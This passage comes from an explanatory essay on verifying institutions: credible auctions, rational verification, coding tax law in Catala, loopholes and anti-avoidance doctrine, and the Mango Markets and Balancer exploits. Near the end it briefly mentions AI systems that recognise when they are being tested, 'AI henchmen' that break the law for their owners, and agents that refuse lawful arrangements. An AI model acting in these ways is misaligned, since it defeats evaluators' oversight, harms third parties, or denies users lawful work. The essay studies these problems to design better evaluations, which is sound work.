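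Software agents make extra names even easier to get, because an owner can copy an agent and open an account for each copy. A platform could require proof of who owns each account, but it would face the same problem American banks have with companies under common ownership. It could instead charge for each account, but that would also deter honest newcomers.

### An auctioneer who invents a bid

So far we have assumed that the auctioneer follows the rules. But in a sealed-bid auction, Ana sees only her own bid, whether she won and what she paid. After opening her bid of 10, the auctioneer could claim that someone else had bid 9 and charge her 9 instead of 8. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this a safe deviation, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut whose wife was upset to find that he had charged an elderly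 customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. Verified software would not have protected the customer unless he could check which bids the auctioneer entered.

An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. Akbarpour and Li proved that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of the three properties in the table. Their basic result assumes that only winners pay and that bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution.

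| Auction | Single sealed round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to exaggerate. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but she does not know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and Ben drops out at 8. The auctioneer can sell to Ana for 8. If she invents a rival and pushes the price to 9, Ana will still be bidding only half the time, so the expected revenue falls to 4.5. Any other price above 8 also brings in less than 8 on average.

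Advertising exchanges run auctions in milliseconds, too quickly for many rounds of bidding. According to *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), concern about transparency led major exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions. The paper gets around the trilemma by using cryptographic commitments, which fix each bid before anyone can read it. The auctioneer therefore has to choose any fake bids before seeing the real ones. The resulting two-round auction is strategy-proof and credible. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) notes that the result also needs a regularity condition on how much buyers value the item. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that later researchers extended the result to one class of auctions with several winners and showed that credibility fails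 outside that class.

The auctioneer might also make a secret deal with one of the bidders. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) argues that an ascending auction with the right reserve price leaves no undetectable deal that would benefit both of them, whereas a first-price auction may leave one. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, point out that a second-price sale does not require the seller to know how far below the price the losing values lie. But they show that a credible ascending procedure reveals those values, while a descending procedure can hide them but lets the seller manipulate the price. A platform for AI agents that bid against one another every day might well want both privacy for losing bidders and a seller who cannot manipulate the price.

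### Checking what happens in equilibrium

Few institutions are strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three options can win, every strategy-proof voting rule makes one voter a dictator. When an agent's best action depends on what the others do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

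An equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness, even in the second-price auction. Suppose Ben bids 20, Ana bids 0 and Cara bids 3. Ben wins and pays 3. Ana cannot gain by changing her bid, since outbidding Ben would cost her 20, and neither Ben nor Cara can do better by changing theirs. These bids are therefore an equilibrium, even though Ben is not the person who values the item most. The claim that the item goes to whoever values it most holds in only some of the auction's equilibria.

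Rational verification automates this kind of check for systems that run over time. The user supplies a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a property, and asks whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in every one. The goals and properties are usually formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds X for "at the next step" and U for "until" to the operators G and F used earlier for the bank's payment rules. For example, a rule that a seller must not ship goods before payment is:

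(¬shipped) U paid

Suppose two trading agents each choose between two venues every day, one supervised by a regulator and one not. They trade whenever they choose the same venue, and each has the goal F trade, meaning that it eventually trades. An ordinary model checker would report that F trade can fail, since there are runs in which the agents choose different venues forever. But no such run is an equilibrium. If the other agent's strategy is fixed, an agent that never trades could achieve its goal by switching to the venue the other is about to choose. So F trade holds in every equilibrium.

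The regulator may also want the agents never to trade at the unsupervised venue:

G ¬(trade ∧ unsupervised)

The property holds if both agents always choose the supervised venue, which is an equilibrium. It fails if both always choose the unsupervised venue, which is also an equilibrium because each agent still reaches its goal. A regulator who checked only that some equilibrium satisfies the property would have no assurance about what the agents will do.

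*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a program that answers such questions. It takes a description of the agents, their goals in LTL and a claim to check. EVE can determine whether an equilibrium exists and whether the claim holds in some or all equilibria, and it can produce strategies that form an equilibrium. The difficult part is deciding whether the other agents could punish a deviation. A run in which an agent misses its goal can come from an equilibrium only if the others can keep the agent from its goal whenever it deviates. EVE converts these questions into parity games, two-player games on a graph in which the winner depends on the positions that recur forever. In the developers' own experiments, EVE compared well with similar tools.

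### Ten agents with ten states each

The main obstacle to using such tools on real institutions is the amount of computation they need. Ten agents with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰ (ten billion) combined states, while a model checker can comfortably list about a million one by one. At a million states a second, going through them all would take nearly three hours. Twenty such agents would have 10²⁰ combined states, which would take about three million years at that rate.

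Equilibrium checks must also account for strategies. An agent without memory that chooses between two moves in each of ten billion combined states has 2 to the power of ten billion possible strategies, a number with about three billion digits. EVE does not check them one by one, but the parity games it builds can still become enormous.

When the goals and the property are arbitrary LTL formulas, rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input, and no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth. For n = 5 this is about four billion, and for n = 10 it has 309 digits. Ordinary LTL model checking needs only polynomial space, meaning memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

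Restricting the formulas makes verification much easier. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) studied a part of LTL called GR(1), whose formulas state that if certain conditions keep recurring, certain responses will too, such as "if customers keep making requests, the system keeps answering". They also studied agents that want a high long-run average payoff. The table gives their results for deciding whether some equilibrium has the property.

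| Agents' goals | Property | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | Polynomial space |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Average payoff | LTL | Polynomial space |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete (quick to check a proposed solution, with no known quick way to find one) |

In these results, difficulty is measured relative to the size of a model that lists every combined state. For the ten agents, that list has ten billion entries, so a method whose running time grows with the square of the list's length could need 10²⁰ steps. The restrictions make reasoning about equilibria easier, but they don't prevent the state explosion.

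Some realistic features make a general method impossible. Gutierrez and colleagues note that rational verification is undecidable for more than two agents with imperfect information. Most traders have imperfect information because they cannot see one another's holdings or plans. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) proved in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* that the problem is also undecidable when each agent's goal is to keep a running balance, such as money or fuel, from falling below zero. For Nash equilibria in these games, a search can eventually confirm that a property fails, but no procedure can confirm every case where it holds. As with the gatekeeper's theorems, these results leave room for proofs about particular systems.

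A proof by hand can sometimes extend the result of a computer search to systems of any size. Kerber and colleagues describe how Tang and Lin did this for Arrow's theorem, which shows that any method of combining rankings of three or more options must violate one of a few fairness conditions. A computer checked every possibility for two voters and three options, and an argument by induction covered all larger cases. Vickrey's proof needs no search, because the number m summarises everything the rivals do. An institution designed so that such a summary exists will be much easier to verify than one where every agent must track every other.

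### Agents that learn or make mistakes

A proof about equilibria applies to agents that have already settled on best replies to one another. Nash showed that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, and *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof. But the theorem does not show that agents will find an equilibrium. Barthe and colleagues object that games often have several equilibria, that agents need to coordinate on one, and that computing one can be very hard. For example, if one of the two trading agents always chooses the supervised venue and the other always chooses the unsupervised one, each is playing its part in a different equilibrium, so they never trade.

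Nash equilibrium also permits threats that no agent would have reason to carry out. Brice and colleagues therefore study subgame-perfect equilibria as well, in which every agent's strategy must remain a best reply after any sequence of events, including ones that should never happen. They point out that if a game has no equilibrium, any claim about what happens "in every equilibrium" is automatically true, so a verifier will approve the system whatever it does. This can happen in some games with average payoffs, and they propose instead checking the responses that come as close to equilibrium as possible.

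Agents that learn as they go may never settle on strategies that can be analysed, or they may settle on conduct that nobody planned, as when pricing algorithms raise prices without any agreement between their owners. EVE can model an agent that changes its behaviour according to fixed instructions, but somebody has to write those instructions in advance.

Strategy-proof mechanisms require less of agents, because honesty is each agent's best strategy even if everyone else makes mistakes. But people are not always honest under them. Barthe and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 20 per cent of psychology graduates applying to Israeli degree programmes clearly misrepresented their preferences, even though the matching procedure was strategy-proof. In Denver and New Orleans, officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference, but few trusted the advice. Barthe and colleagues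 suggest giving participants formal proofs that their own computers can check. This might persuade software agents more easily than parents, who would have to trust the proof checker instead of the officials.

Early evidence on language models is mixed. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran second-price auctions with three AI bidders. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won all 30 trials with each of two small Llama models. It bid exactly 90 every time with one model, but only once with the other, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that incentive guarantees do not automatically carry over to the behaviour of language models. The experiment was small, and the mistakes may have cost the bidder little. In their example the next-highest value is 65, and against a bid of 65, any bid from 75 to 100 wins at the same price. But a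 bid of 75 would have lost to a rival bid of 80, and a bid of 100 against a rival bid of 95 would have won the item for 5 more than it was worth to the bidder.

Albayaydh and Zhao recommend testing agents again whenever their owners change the underlying model, and checking incentives directly instead of looking only at who wins. In their experiment they could tell that a bid was dishonest because they had assigned the values, but a real platform has only the bids.

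## Can a law be written as code and checked?

Economists can write the rules of an auction as mathematics from the start, but legislatures write laws in prose, which somebody has to translate before a computer can check it. Translation is most practical for laws that already describe a calculation, such as those on income tax, pensions and family benefits. Governments already run these laws as software, and the mistakes are expensive. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) cites a pandemic relief payment that the US tax service programmed incorrectly, so that nearly a million Americans received the wrong amount or nothing.

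### A tax rate with two exceptions

Catala is a programming language designed to follow how legislators draft laws. A statute usually states a general case and then lists exceptions, sometimes many pages later or in a different statute. In most programming languages, programmers tend to gather everything in one place and deal with the special cases first. Rearranging a law this way involves interpreting it, which is a job for lawyers.

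Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use a simplified income tax as an example. One article sets the rate at 20 per cent. Another lowers it to 10 per cent for households with an income of 10,000 dollars or less, and a third sets it at 15 per cent for households with three or more children. In Catala, the general case and the low-income exception look roughly like this:

```
definition rate equals 20%

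exception definition rate
  under condition income <= $10,000
  consequence equals 10%
```

The programmer puts each piece of code directly below the article it translates. A lawyer can then compare the two, and when the legislature amends an article, the programmer knows which lines to change.

Catala handles exceptions with default logic, a logic for conclusions that hold unless something defeats them. In classical logic, learning more never removes a conclusion. In default logic it can. We may conclude that a household pays 20 per cent, and withdraw the conclusion on learning that its income is 9,000 dollars. Catala's compiler, the program that turns Catala code into a form a computer can run, collects the scattered definitions into a single expression, with the exceptions before the bar and the general case after it:

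⟨ income ≤ 10,000 : 10%, children ≥ 3 : 15% | always : 20% ⟩

If no exception applies, the program uses the general case. If exactly one applies, the program uses that one. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict, even when they would give the same answer. Four households are enough to try every combination:

| Income (dollars) | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% rate, tax of 0 |
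| 0 | 3 | Conflict |
| 10,000.01 | 2 | 20% rate, tax of 2,000 |
| 10,000.01 | 3 | 15% rate, tax of 1,500 |

The conflict comes from the law itself, because both exceptions cover a poor household with three children and the text gives neither priority. A lawyer might argue that doubts in tax law should favour the taxpayer, which would give 10 per cent. The programmer can then write that priority into the code.

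Catala has no loops or recursion, so every program finishes and the halting problem does not arise. Merigoux and colleagues say the restriction matters little, because they have never found a circular reference in the statutes they have worked on.

### What the compiler proof covers

A correct translation of the law is no use if the compiler changes its meaning. The riskiest step is turning Catala's exceptions into ordinary code. Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove this step correct, meaning that if the original expression produces a value, the compiled one produces the same value. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person about a month. While writing it, the researchers found that the theorem they first planned to prove was false, and they had to find another that still gave the guarantee.

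The proof covers a simplified core of the language, and the working compiler does not use the verified code. Its developers compared the two versions of the translation, each about 100 lines long, by reading them side by side. Goutagny and colleagues later found that programs compiled to Python rounded some numbers differently from Catala's reference interpreter, and they supplied a correction. The theorem concerned exceptions and did not cover rounding in Python.

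### Section 121 and the French family benefits

The researchers tried Catala on section 121 of the US tax code, which a lawyer working with them considered one of the code's hardest sections. It exempts some of the profit from selling a main home if the seller owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The limit is $250,000, but a later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for married couples who file together and meet certain conditions. Couples who don't meet them get the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if unmarried, so the program has to rerun part of the law on a hypothetical case. For a recently widowed seller, it has to check whether the couple met the conditions just before the spouse died.

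Programming the section forced the team to settle questions that a reader might pass over. Catala has no built-in length for a year, so they had to look up the regulation that defines two years as 730 days. They also had to decide whether the two years of ownership and the two years of residence must overlap (they need not). In four two-hour sessions, programmers and tax lawyers translated about 15 per cent of the section, including its most-used exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues conclude that a small team could translate the whole tax code in a few years, which is a large extrapolation from part of one section.

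They also tested whether lawyers can check the result. Eighteen French law students who had no programming experience and did not know American tax law read part of the section 121 code, in which the researchers had planted an error by reversing a comparison. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of them had missed the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction. However, no proof about the compiler would have caught the error those five approved.

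The team translated the whole French family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code, into a program. Its answers matched those of the official online simulator on a set of test cases. The team then read the simulator's source code, partly because the simulator did not handle children in the care of social services. They found that it applied an income cap to one-child families in the overseas territories, although one article exempts them. The simulator's developers corrected the error after the researchers reported it. The comparison had not revealed it, presumably because none of the test cases involved such a family.

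### Finding the untested cases automatically

CUTECat, the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala, looks for such cases systematically. It runs a program on one set of facts and records each condition the program tests. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to find facts that fit. In the tax example, it starts with a household with no income and no children. Reversing "fewer than three children" produces the household with three children and reveals the conflict. Reversing the income condition produces the household with 10,000.01 dollars.

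Each test represents every household that would take the same path through the program. If CUTECat explored every path and could represent every condition to the solver, it would in effect prove that no other conflict or missing case exists. It falls short because it only partly supports calculations with dates and lists, where it tries particular values and may miss others.

The largest trial of CUTECat used the code for French tenants' housing benefits, part of a program of 19,655 lines including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours and found one real conflict, involving people who share a bedroom with flatmates. A programmer had already noticed this conflict by hand and asked the authorities, who thought the case unlikely and left it unresolved. Goutagny and colleagues also made 20 faulty versions of the program by deleting exceptions, duplicating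 them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20 faults, in about half a second on average.

All 20 faults produced either a conflict or a case with no answer, and a tool can detect both without being given the right answer. If a programmer types 16 per cent instead of 15, the program runs without an error and gives the wrong tax. To catch that, a lawyer has to work out the right answer for the test case. CUTECat therefore tries to choose round sums of money, which are easier to calculate by hand. A lawyer would also have to discard some test cases, because they place households in combinations of territory and housing zone that do not exist.

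### Two readings of "whichever is applicable"

A program can also hide an ambiguity if its author adopts one reading without noticing another. Sarah Lawsky, a tax law scholar whose work inspired Catala, found an example in section 121. People who have to sell early, such as because of a new job, get a reduced limit. For couples, the statute reduces the limit under one of two paragraphs, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which applies when only one spouse has lived in the home for two years.

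Suppose a husband has met the two-year tests and his wife has lived in the house for 12 months. One reading calculates each spouse's limit separately:

250,000 + (12/24 × 250,000) = 375,000 dollars

The other reading reduces the couple's joint limit, and the result depends on whose period counts. Using the wife's 12 months gives 250,000 dollars, using the husband's full period gives 500,000, and averaging the two gives 375,000. The tax service has since settled the question by regulation, choosing separate limits.

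*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) tested whether a language model could find this known problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, three increasingly specific prompts. It identified the inconsistency only when the prompt quoted the words "whichever is applicable". Adding a translation of the section into Prolog, a language for logical rules, did not improve the score. The researchers ran each prompt once in the main experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models would perform, or even of how reliably GPT-4o would repeat it.

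GPT-4o's Prolog translation contained four major errors. It included only one of the two readings, so it could not have shown that they differ. It based the reduced limit on the time spent living in the home, although the statute uses the shortest of three periods. It reduced the limit even for people who qualified in full, and it let one spouse's history count for both. GPT-5 helped find these errors by comparing the program with Lawsky's published code.

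The corrected program calculated the result under both readings and searched for facts that made the results differ. It gave the same answers every time, and its pattern of differences matched Lawsky's. The match is weaker evidence than it would be if two teams had worked separately, because Yadamsuren and colleagues had corrected their program against Lawsky's code. They nevertheless present the match as independent confirmation.

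### How far tax authorities have gone

The best-documented official use of such methods is at the French tax authority. Its income tax program had about 80,000 lines of code in a custom language from 1990 and 6,000 more in C. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes how researchers reconstructed the exact meaning of the old language and designed a cleaner one, M++, to help the authority replace its system. They were using the new tools to speed up and debug the calculation, and their eventual goal was to prove it correct.

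That work shows that a tax authority will cooperate with programming-language researchers, but by 2022 the work had not produced a proved tax system. Most public bodies that automate benefits or taxes rely on officials to invent test cases, work out the answers from the law and compare them with the software's. Goutagny and colleagues call this method costly, and it can miss unusual cases. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff at one French administration where lawyers wrote a description of the law for programmers, who then spent hours on the phone asking what it meant.

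### Correct tax on income moved to next year

These tools can give good evidence that a program calculates what its authors intended, that its exceptions do not clash, and that it has an answer for every case. A law can pass all these checks and still have a loophole. The simplified income tax has one even after its conflict is resolved. A couple with two children who expect to earn 12,000 dollars this year and 8,000 next year would pay 2,400 and then 800, or 3,200 in total. If an employer agrees to pay 2,000 of this year's wages next January instead, their income is 10,000 in each year and they pay 1,000 each time. This saves them 1,200 dollars, even though the program calculates every figure correctly.

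A checker could expose the weakness if someone asked it to test whether a household with more income always has more left after tax. The property fails because a household with an income of 10,000 dollars keeps 9,000, while one with 10,001 keeps about 8,001. As with the three transfers of 4,000, a person first has to think of the property to test. The legislature might also consider moving wages between years acceptable, in which case the couple have not used a loophole.

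### Vehicles in the park

Some legal terms are also hard to translate into code because it is unclear exactly which cases they cover. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but an electric toy car might or might not be one. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words open texture. Better drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases but cannot remove them all, because the people who write a rule cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in the cases they failed to imagine. For example, someone who bans vehicles to keep the park quiet has not yet weighed that quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars.

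Section 121 contains terms of this kind. A home must be the seller's "principal residence", and a seller may qualify for the reduced limit because of "unforeseen circumstances". The Catala program takes as input the dates between which the house was the seller's principal residence, so somebody has to resolve any doubt about residence before the program starts.

According to Grimmelmann, the areas of law best suited to programming use rules instead of standards, involve people who value clarity highly, and have recurring structures. Researchers have made some progress with less precise law. Grimmelmann mentions s(LAW), a system that handles ambiguity and official discretion by producing a separate answer for each way of resolving them. A lawyer can then see how much depends on a disputed term, though the system does not settle what the term means.

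### How courts deal with loopholes nobody foresaw

Courts and legislatures use open-ended terms partly to deal with conduct that nobody anticipated. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that her company owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it a few days later so that the shares passed to her. American law did not tax transfers made as part of a corporate reorganisation, and her steps matched the statute's definition. The Supreme Court still ruled against her, because the second company had no business purpose and the transaction was not what Congress had meant by a reorganisation.

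Lawyers call this approach substance over form. Congress wrote a version of it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Several other countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax advantage even when the taxpayer has complied with every specific provision. The United Kingdom's rule, enacted in 2013, covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. One factor in applying it is whether the result fits the policy behind the provisions.

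General anti-avoidance rules work as standards, despite their name, and they make the law harder to predict. Yadamsuren and colleagues cite research that found American anti-abuse doctrines have added confusion, particularly where a provision is purely formal and a taxpayer might expect only the form to matter.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A lawmaker works out the content of a rule once, whereas judges work out what a standard requires case by case, and people who want to know where they stand have to pay for advice meanwhile. Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 dollars to write and 100 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 100,000 to write and 1,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases n satisfies

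n > (1,000,000 − 100,000) / (1,000 − 100) = 1,000

The figures are invented, but they reflect Kaplow's main conclusion that rules suit frequent, similar conduct and standards suit rare or varied conduct. People may also obey a rule more closely than a standard because they can more easily find out what it requires.

Kaplow pointed out that a rule could in principle produce any result a standard would if the lawmaker had the same information in advance, but lawmakers lack that information about a loophole they didn't foresee. A loophole can also make a rare case common, because advisers sell a successful scheme to many clients. A standard can cover the first users, and the legislature can then write a rule for the rest, although writing one takes time.

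Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan doubted that standards would work as well as this suggests. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they studied attempts to stop British companies from keeping debts out of their published accounts. They used the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They argued that when broad principles based on economic substance replace detailed rules to prevent this, the detail tends to come back. Companies demand certainty, regulators issue guidance, and courts hesitate to punish people under a principle whose meaning nobody could have known. Advisers can then work around the guidance as they worked around the rules.

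The American guidance on cash reports from companies with a common owner partly supports this argument. A customer can read the guidance's list of relevant factors and hire separate staff for each company. But the list is not final, so a bank can still disregard the arrangement. McBarnet and Whelan give good reasons to expect standards to harden, but they do not show that standards become useless.

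### The Mango Markets case

A cryptocurrency case shows how a standard can fail to cover conduct that software permits. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets, an exchange run automatically by software, and used them to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token. He then bought MNGO on the outside markets that supplied the exchange's price. As the price soared, one account showed an enormous profit. The software let customers borrow against their profits, so he borrowed and withdrew cryptocurrency worth about $110 million. The price then collapsed, leaving the exchange with collateral worth far less than the loans. Eisenberg said publicly that he had used the exchange as designed.

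Prosecutors relied on general offences, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, the trial judge set aside all three verdicts, but not all for the same reason. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown a sufficient connection between those crimes and the New York district where they brought the case. This venue ruling did not establish that the trades were lawful, and American law generally allows a new trial in the right place.

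The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. The offence requires deception about something important, and the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had told the exchange anything false. The exchange's software calculated the value of his account from market prices. The exchange had no terms forbidding what he did, and it did not require him to promise repayment when he borrowed.

The acquittal is therefore the part of the case that bears on loopholes. It shows that a broad standard may be of little help when an institution has never stated what it expects of its users. A jury and a judge considered the same broad offence and the same facts, and reached opposite results. If the exchange's terms had banned price manipulation or required borrowers to state that they intended to repay, prosecutors would have had a clearer falsehood to point to. One trial judge's ruling does not bind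 other courts, and it does not mean that any act the software allows is legal.

### Does vagueness prevent verification?

A law needs vague terms such as "abusive" or "reasonable" if judges are to close unforeseen loopholes. Because a verifier needs exact terms, this vagueness makes one important property of the law impossible to verify, but many other properties can still be verified.

Suppose a tax law gives a relief to anyone who meets certain conditions, unless a tribunal finds the arrangement abusive:

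relief(x) ↔ conditions(x) ∧ ¬found_abusive(x)

A verifier cannot calculate found_abusive(x) from the facts, but it can treat the finding as an input that may be true or false, as s(LAW) does with official discretion. It can then prove statements that hold either way. For instance, it could show that no arrangement is taxed twice, that officials cannot refuse the relief without a finding, or that the tribunal always has a chance to rule before a refund becomes final. If the law includes a precise list of arrangements that are never abusive, the verifier can check that part completely.

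Formal verification cannot prove that the tribunal will make the finding whenever an arrangement defeats the law's purpose, unless it assumes that the tribunal judges correctly. Yet this is usually what people want to know when they ask whether the law has loopholes. Evidence for the assumption would have to come from the tribunal's past decisions, independence and workload. Eisenberg's case shows the risk of treating such an assumption as a formality.

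Removing the vague term would not solve the problem either. The law would then be a pure rule, and a verifier could prove everything about how it operates, including that the couple who move their wages pay 2,000 dollars, but not that the legislature was content with that result. Keeping the standard therefore loses no proof of the law's purpose. It makes individual outcomes less certain, but it adds a person who may be able to act on that purpose.

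### AI agents that follow a law's purpose

Another response is to change the agents. Kolt and colleagues propose designing AI systems that use methods of legal interpretation as well as obeying legal rules. Their example is an agent told to "respect privacy" and then asked to reveal who runs some anonymous social media accounts, using only public information. A literal reading might allow this because the information is public. A legally aligned agent would look at similar past cases and ask what the instruction was meant to achieve. Kolt and colleagues say that how to make AI systems follow both the letter and the spirit of the law is still an open question.

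*Law-Following AI* (2025) explains why this has become practical. Earlier scholars mostly expected programmers to convert a few laws into fixed code, because computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. Language models can now interpret it with some reliability. The article contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits their owners. It argues that people who want to use agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should first have to show that the agents follow the law.

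The article mainly discusses conduct that would be illegal if a person did it. Loopholes are harder to address, because an agent can use one without breaking the rule. A general anti-avoidance rule helps, because an agent that wants to state its owner's tax correctly must then consider whether a tribunal would cancel the tax advantage. Mango Markets had no equivalent term, so an agent would have had to infer from the exchange's design that its users did not expect to lose their deposits.

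Verifying that an agent follows a law's purpose would require specifying that purpose, which brings back the difficulty Hart described. A more realistic method is to test the agent on cases where a law's wording and purpose conflict, and compare its choices with the judgement of lawyers. Kolt and colleagues recommend several evaluations that would help, including tests of what agents do as well as what they write, reviews by human experts and deliberate attempts to make agents misbehave. They note that the same agent may act differently between runs, that developers have an incentive to tune their systems to known tests, and that some AI systems can recognise when they are being tested.

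The tests would also need correct answers to grade against. Past court decisions could supply some, but an agent may have read them during training, so new cases would be the most informative. Lawyers will sometimes disagree about new cases, as they might about the couple who asked for part of their wages in January. An agent that refused every arrangement a court might one day reject would score well on avoiding loopholes but deny its owner a good deal of lawful tax planning, so evaluators would have to count refusals of lawful arrangements as errors too.

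## Why can a system with valid proofs still fail?

Mango Markets had never stated what it expected of its users, but Balancer, another cryptocurrency exchange that runs on software, had part of its code formally verified. In 2022 the firm Certora proved that this code had two properties that investors would want. In November 2025 attackers still took more than 100 million dollars from that part of the exchange, using trades that neither property ruled out.

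### What Certora had proved

Balancer consists of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that hold assets and transfer them automatically. Investors deposit cryptocurrencies in a shared pool and receive pool tokens, which work like shares in a fund. Other customers use the pool to swap one currency for another. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the firm had proved that users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply, and that nobody can create new pool tokens without adding to the pool's assets. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the users' balances, S the total supply and A the assets, with a prime (′) for the amount after a transaction. The two properties are then:

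b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ S

if S′ > S, then A′ > A

These rule out counterfeit shares. Neither concerns the price of a swap, and Balancer's software sometimes rounded that price in the customer's favour.

For example, an invented exchange has a pool of 100 gold coins and 100 silver coins. A gold coin is worth 1.5 silver coins, so the pool is worth 250 silver, and investors hold 250 shares worth 1 silver each. A customer says how many coins she wants, and the software calculates the price and rounds it down to a whole coin.

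She asks for 1 gold coin. The exact price is 1.5 silver, which is rounded down, so she pays 1. Then she asks for 2 silver coins. The exact price is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33 gold, which is also rounded down, so she pays with her 1 gold coin. She started with 1 silver coin and now has 2, and she can repeat the trades.

| | Gold in pool | Silver in pool | Value in silver | Shares | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
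| At the start | 100 | 100 | 250 | 250 | 1.000 |
| After she buys 1 gold | 99 | 101 | 249.5 | 250 | 0.998 |
| After she buys 2 silver | 100 | 99 | 249 | 250 | 0.996 |
| After 100 round trips | 100 | 0 | 150 | 250 | 0.600 |

The investors' holdings always add up to 250 shares, and the software never creates new shares, so both properties hold on every line of the table. The investors still lose 40 per cent of their money. If the software rounded prices up instead, the customer would pay 2 silver for the gold coin and could get only 1 back for it.

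Balancer's tokens divide into units far smaller than a coin, so in a pool of normal size the error was too small to matter. The attackers first drained the pools to tiny amounts, so the error was no longer negligible.

### The properties Certora named afterwards

Certora has since identified two further properties that would have exposed this kind of error. One is that swapping a token for another and then swapping back never leaves the customer with more than she had. The other is that no operation by a user lowers the value of a single pool token. If V is the value of the pool, this means:

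V′/S′ ≥ V/S

Both fail in the gold and silver exchange. The round trip turns 1 silver coin into 2, and the value per share falls from 1.000 to 0.998 on the first swap.

As worded, the round-trip property covers only a swap and its reversal, although Certora describes it as ruling out gains from any combination of swaps. Suppose another exchange trades gold for silver at one to one, silver for copper at one to one, and copper for gold at two gold coins per copper coin. A customer who makes any of these swaps and reverses it ends up where she began, so the exchange satisfies the property. But she can double her gold by trading it for silver, the silver for copper, and the copper for gold.

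The share-value property catches this. Let g, s and c be the prices at which we value gold, silver and copper. The pool avoids a loss on each of the three swaps only if s ≤ g, c ≤ s and 2g ≤ c. Together these imply 2g ≤ g, which is impossible for a positive price, so at least one swap must lower the pool's value. However, the property needs a list of prices, and the Mango Markets case showed what can happen when a customer can move the prices the software uses.

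Part of the problem was that Certora's proofs used a simplified version of some of the pool's arithmetic. The firm now warns that such simplifications can hide small rounding errors that build up. A better specification might therefore have needed a more exact model as well. Certora had the same difficulty with the next version of Balancer, which does not contain the error. The central contract was too complex for the firm's tool, so Certora checked the round-trip property on a simplified pool and added tests where the arithmetic was too hard for complete proofs. It says that this does not rule out every possible exploit.

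### A warning of "undetermined severity"

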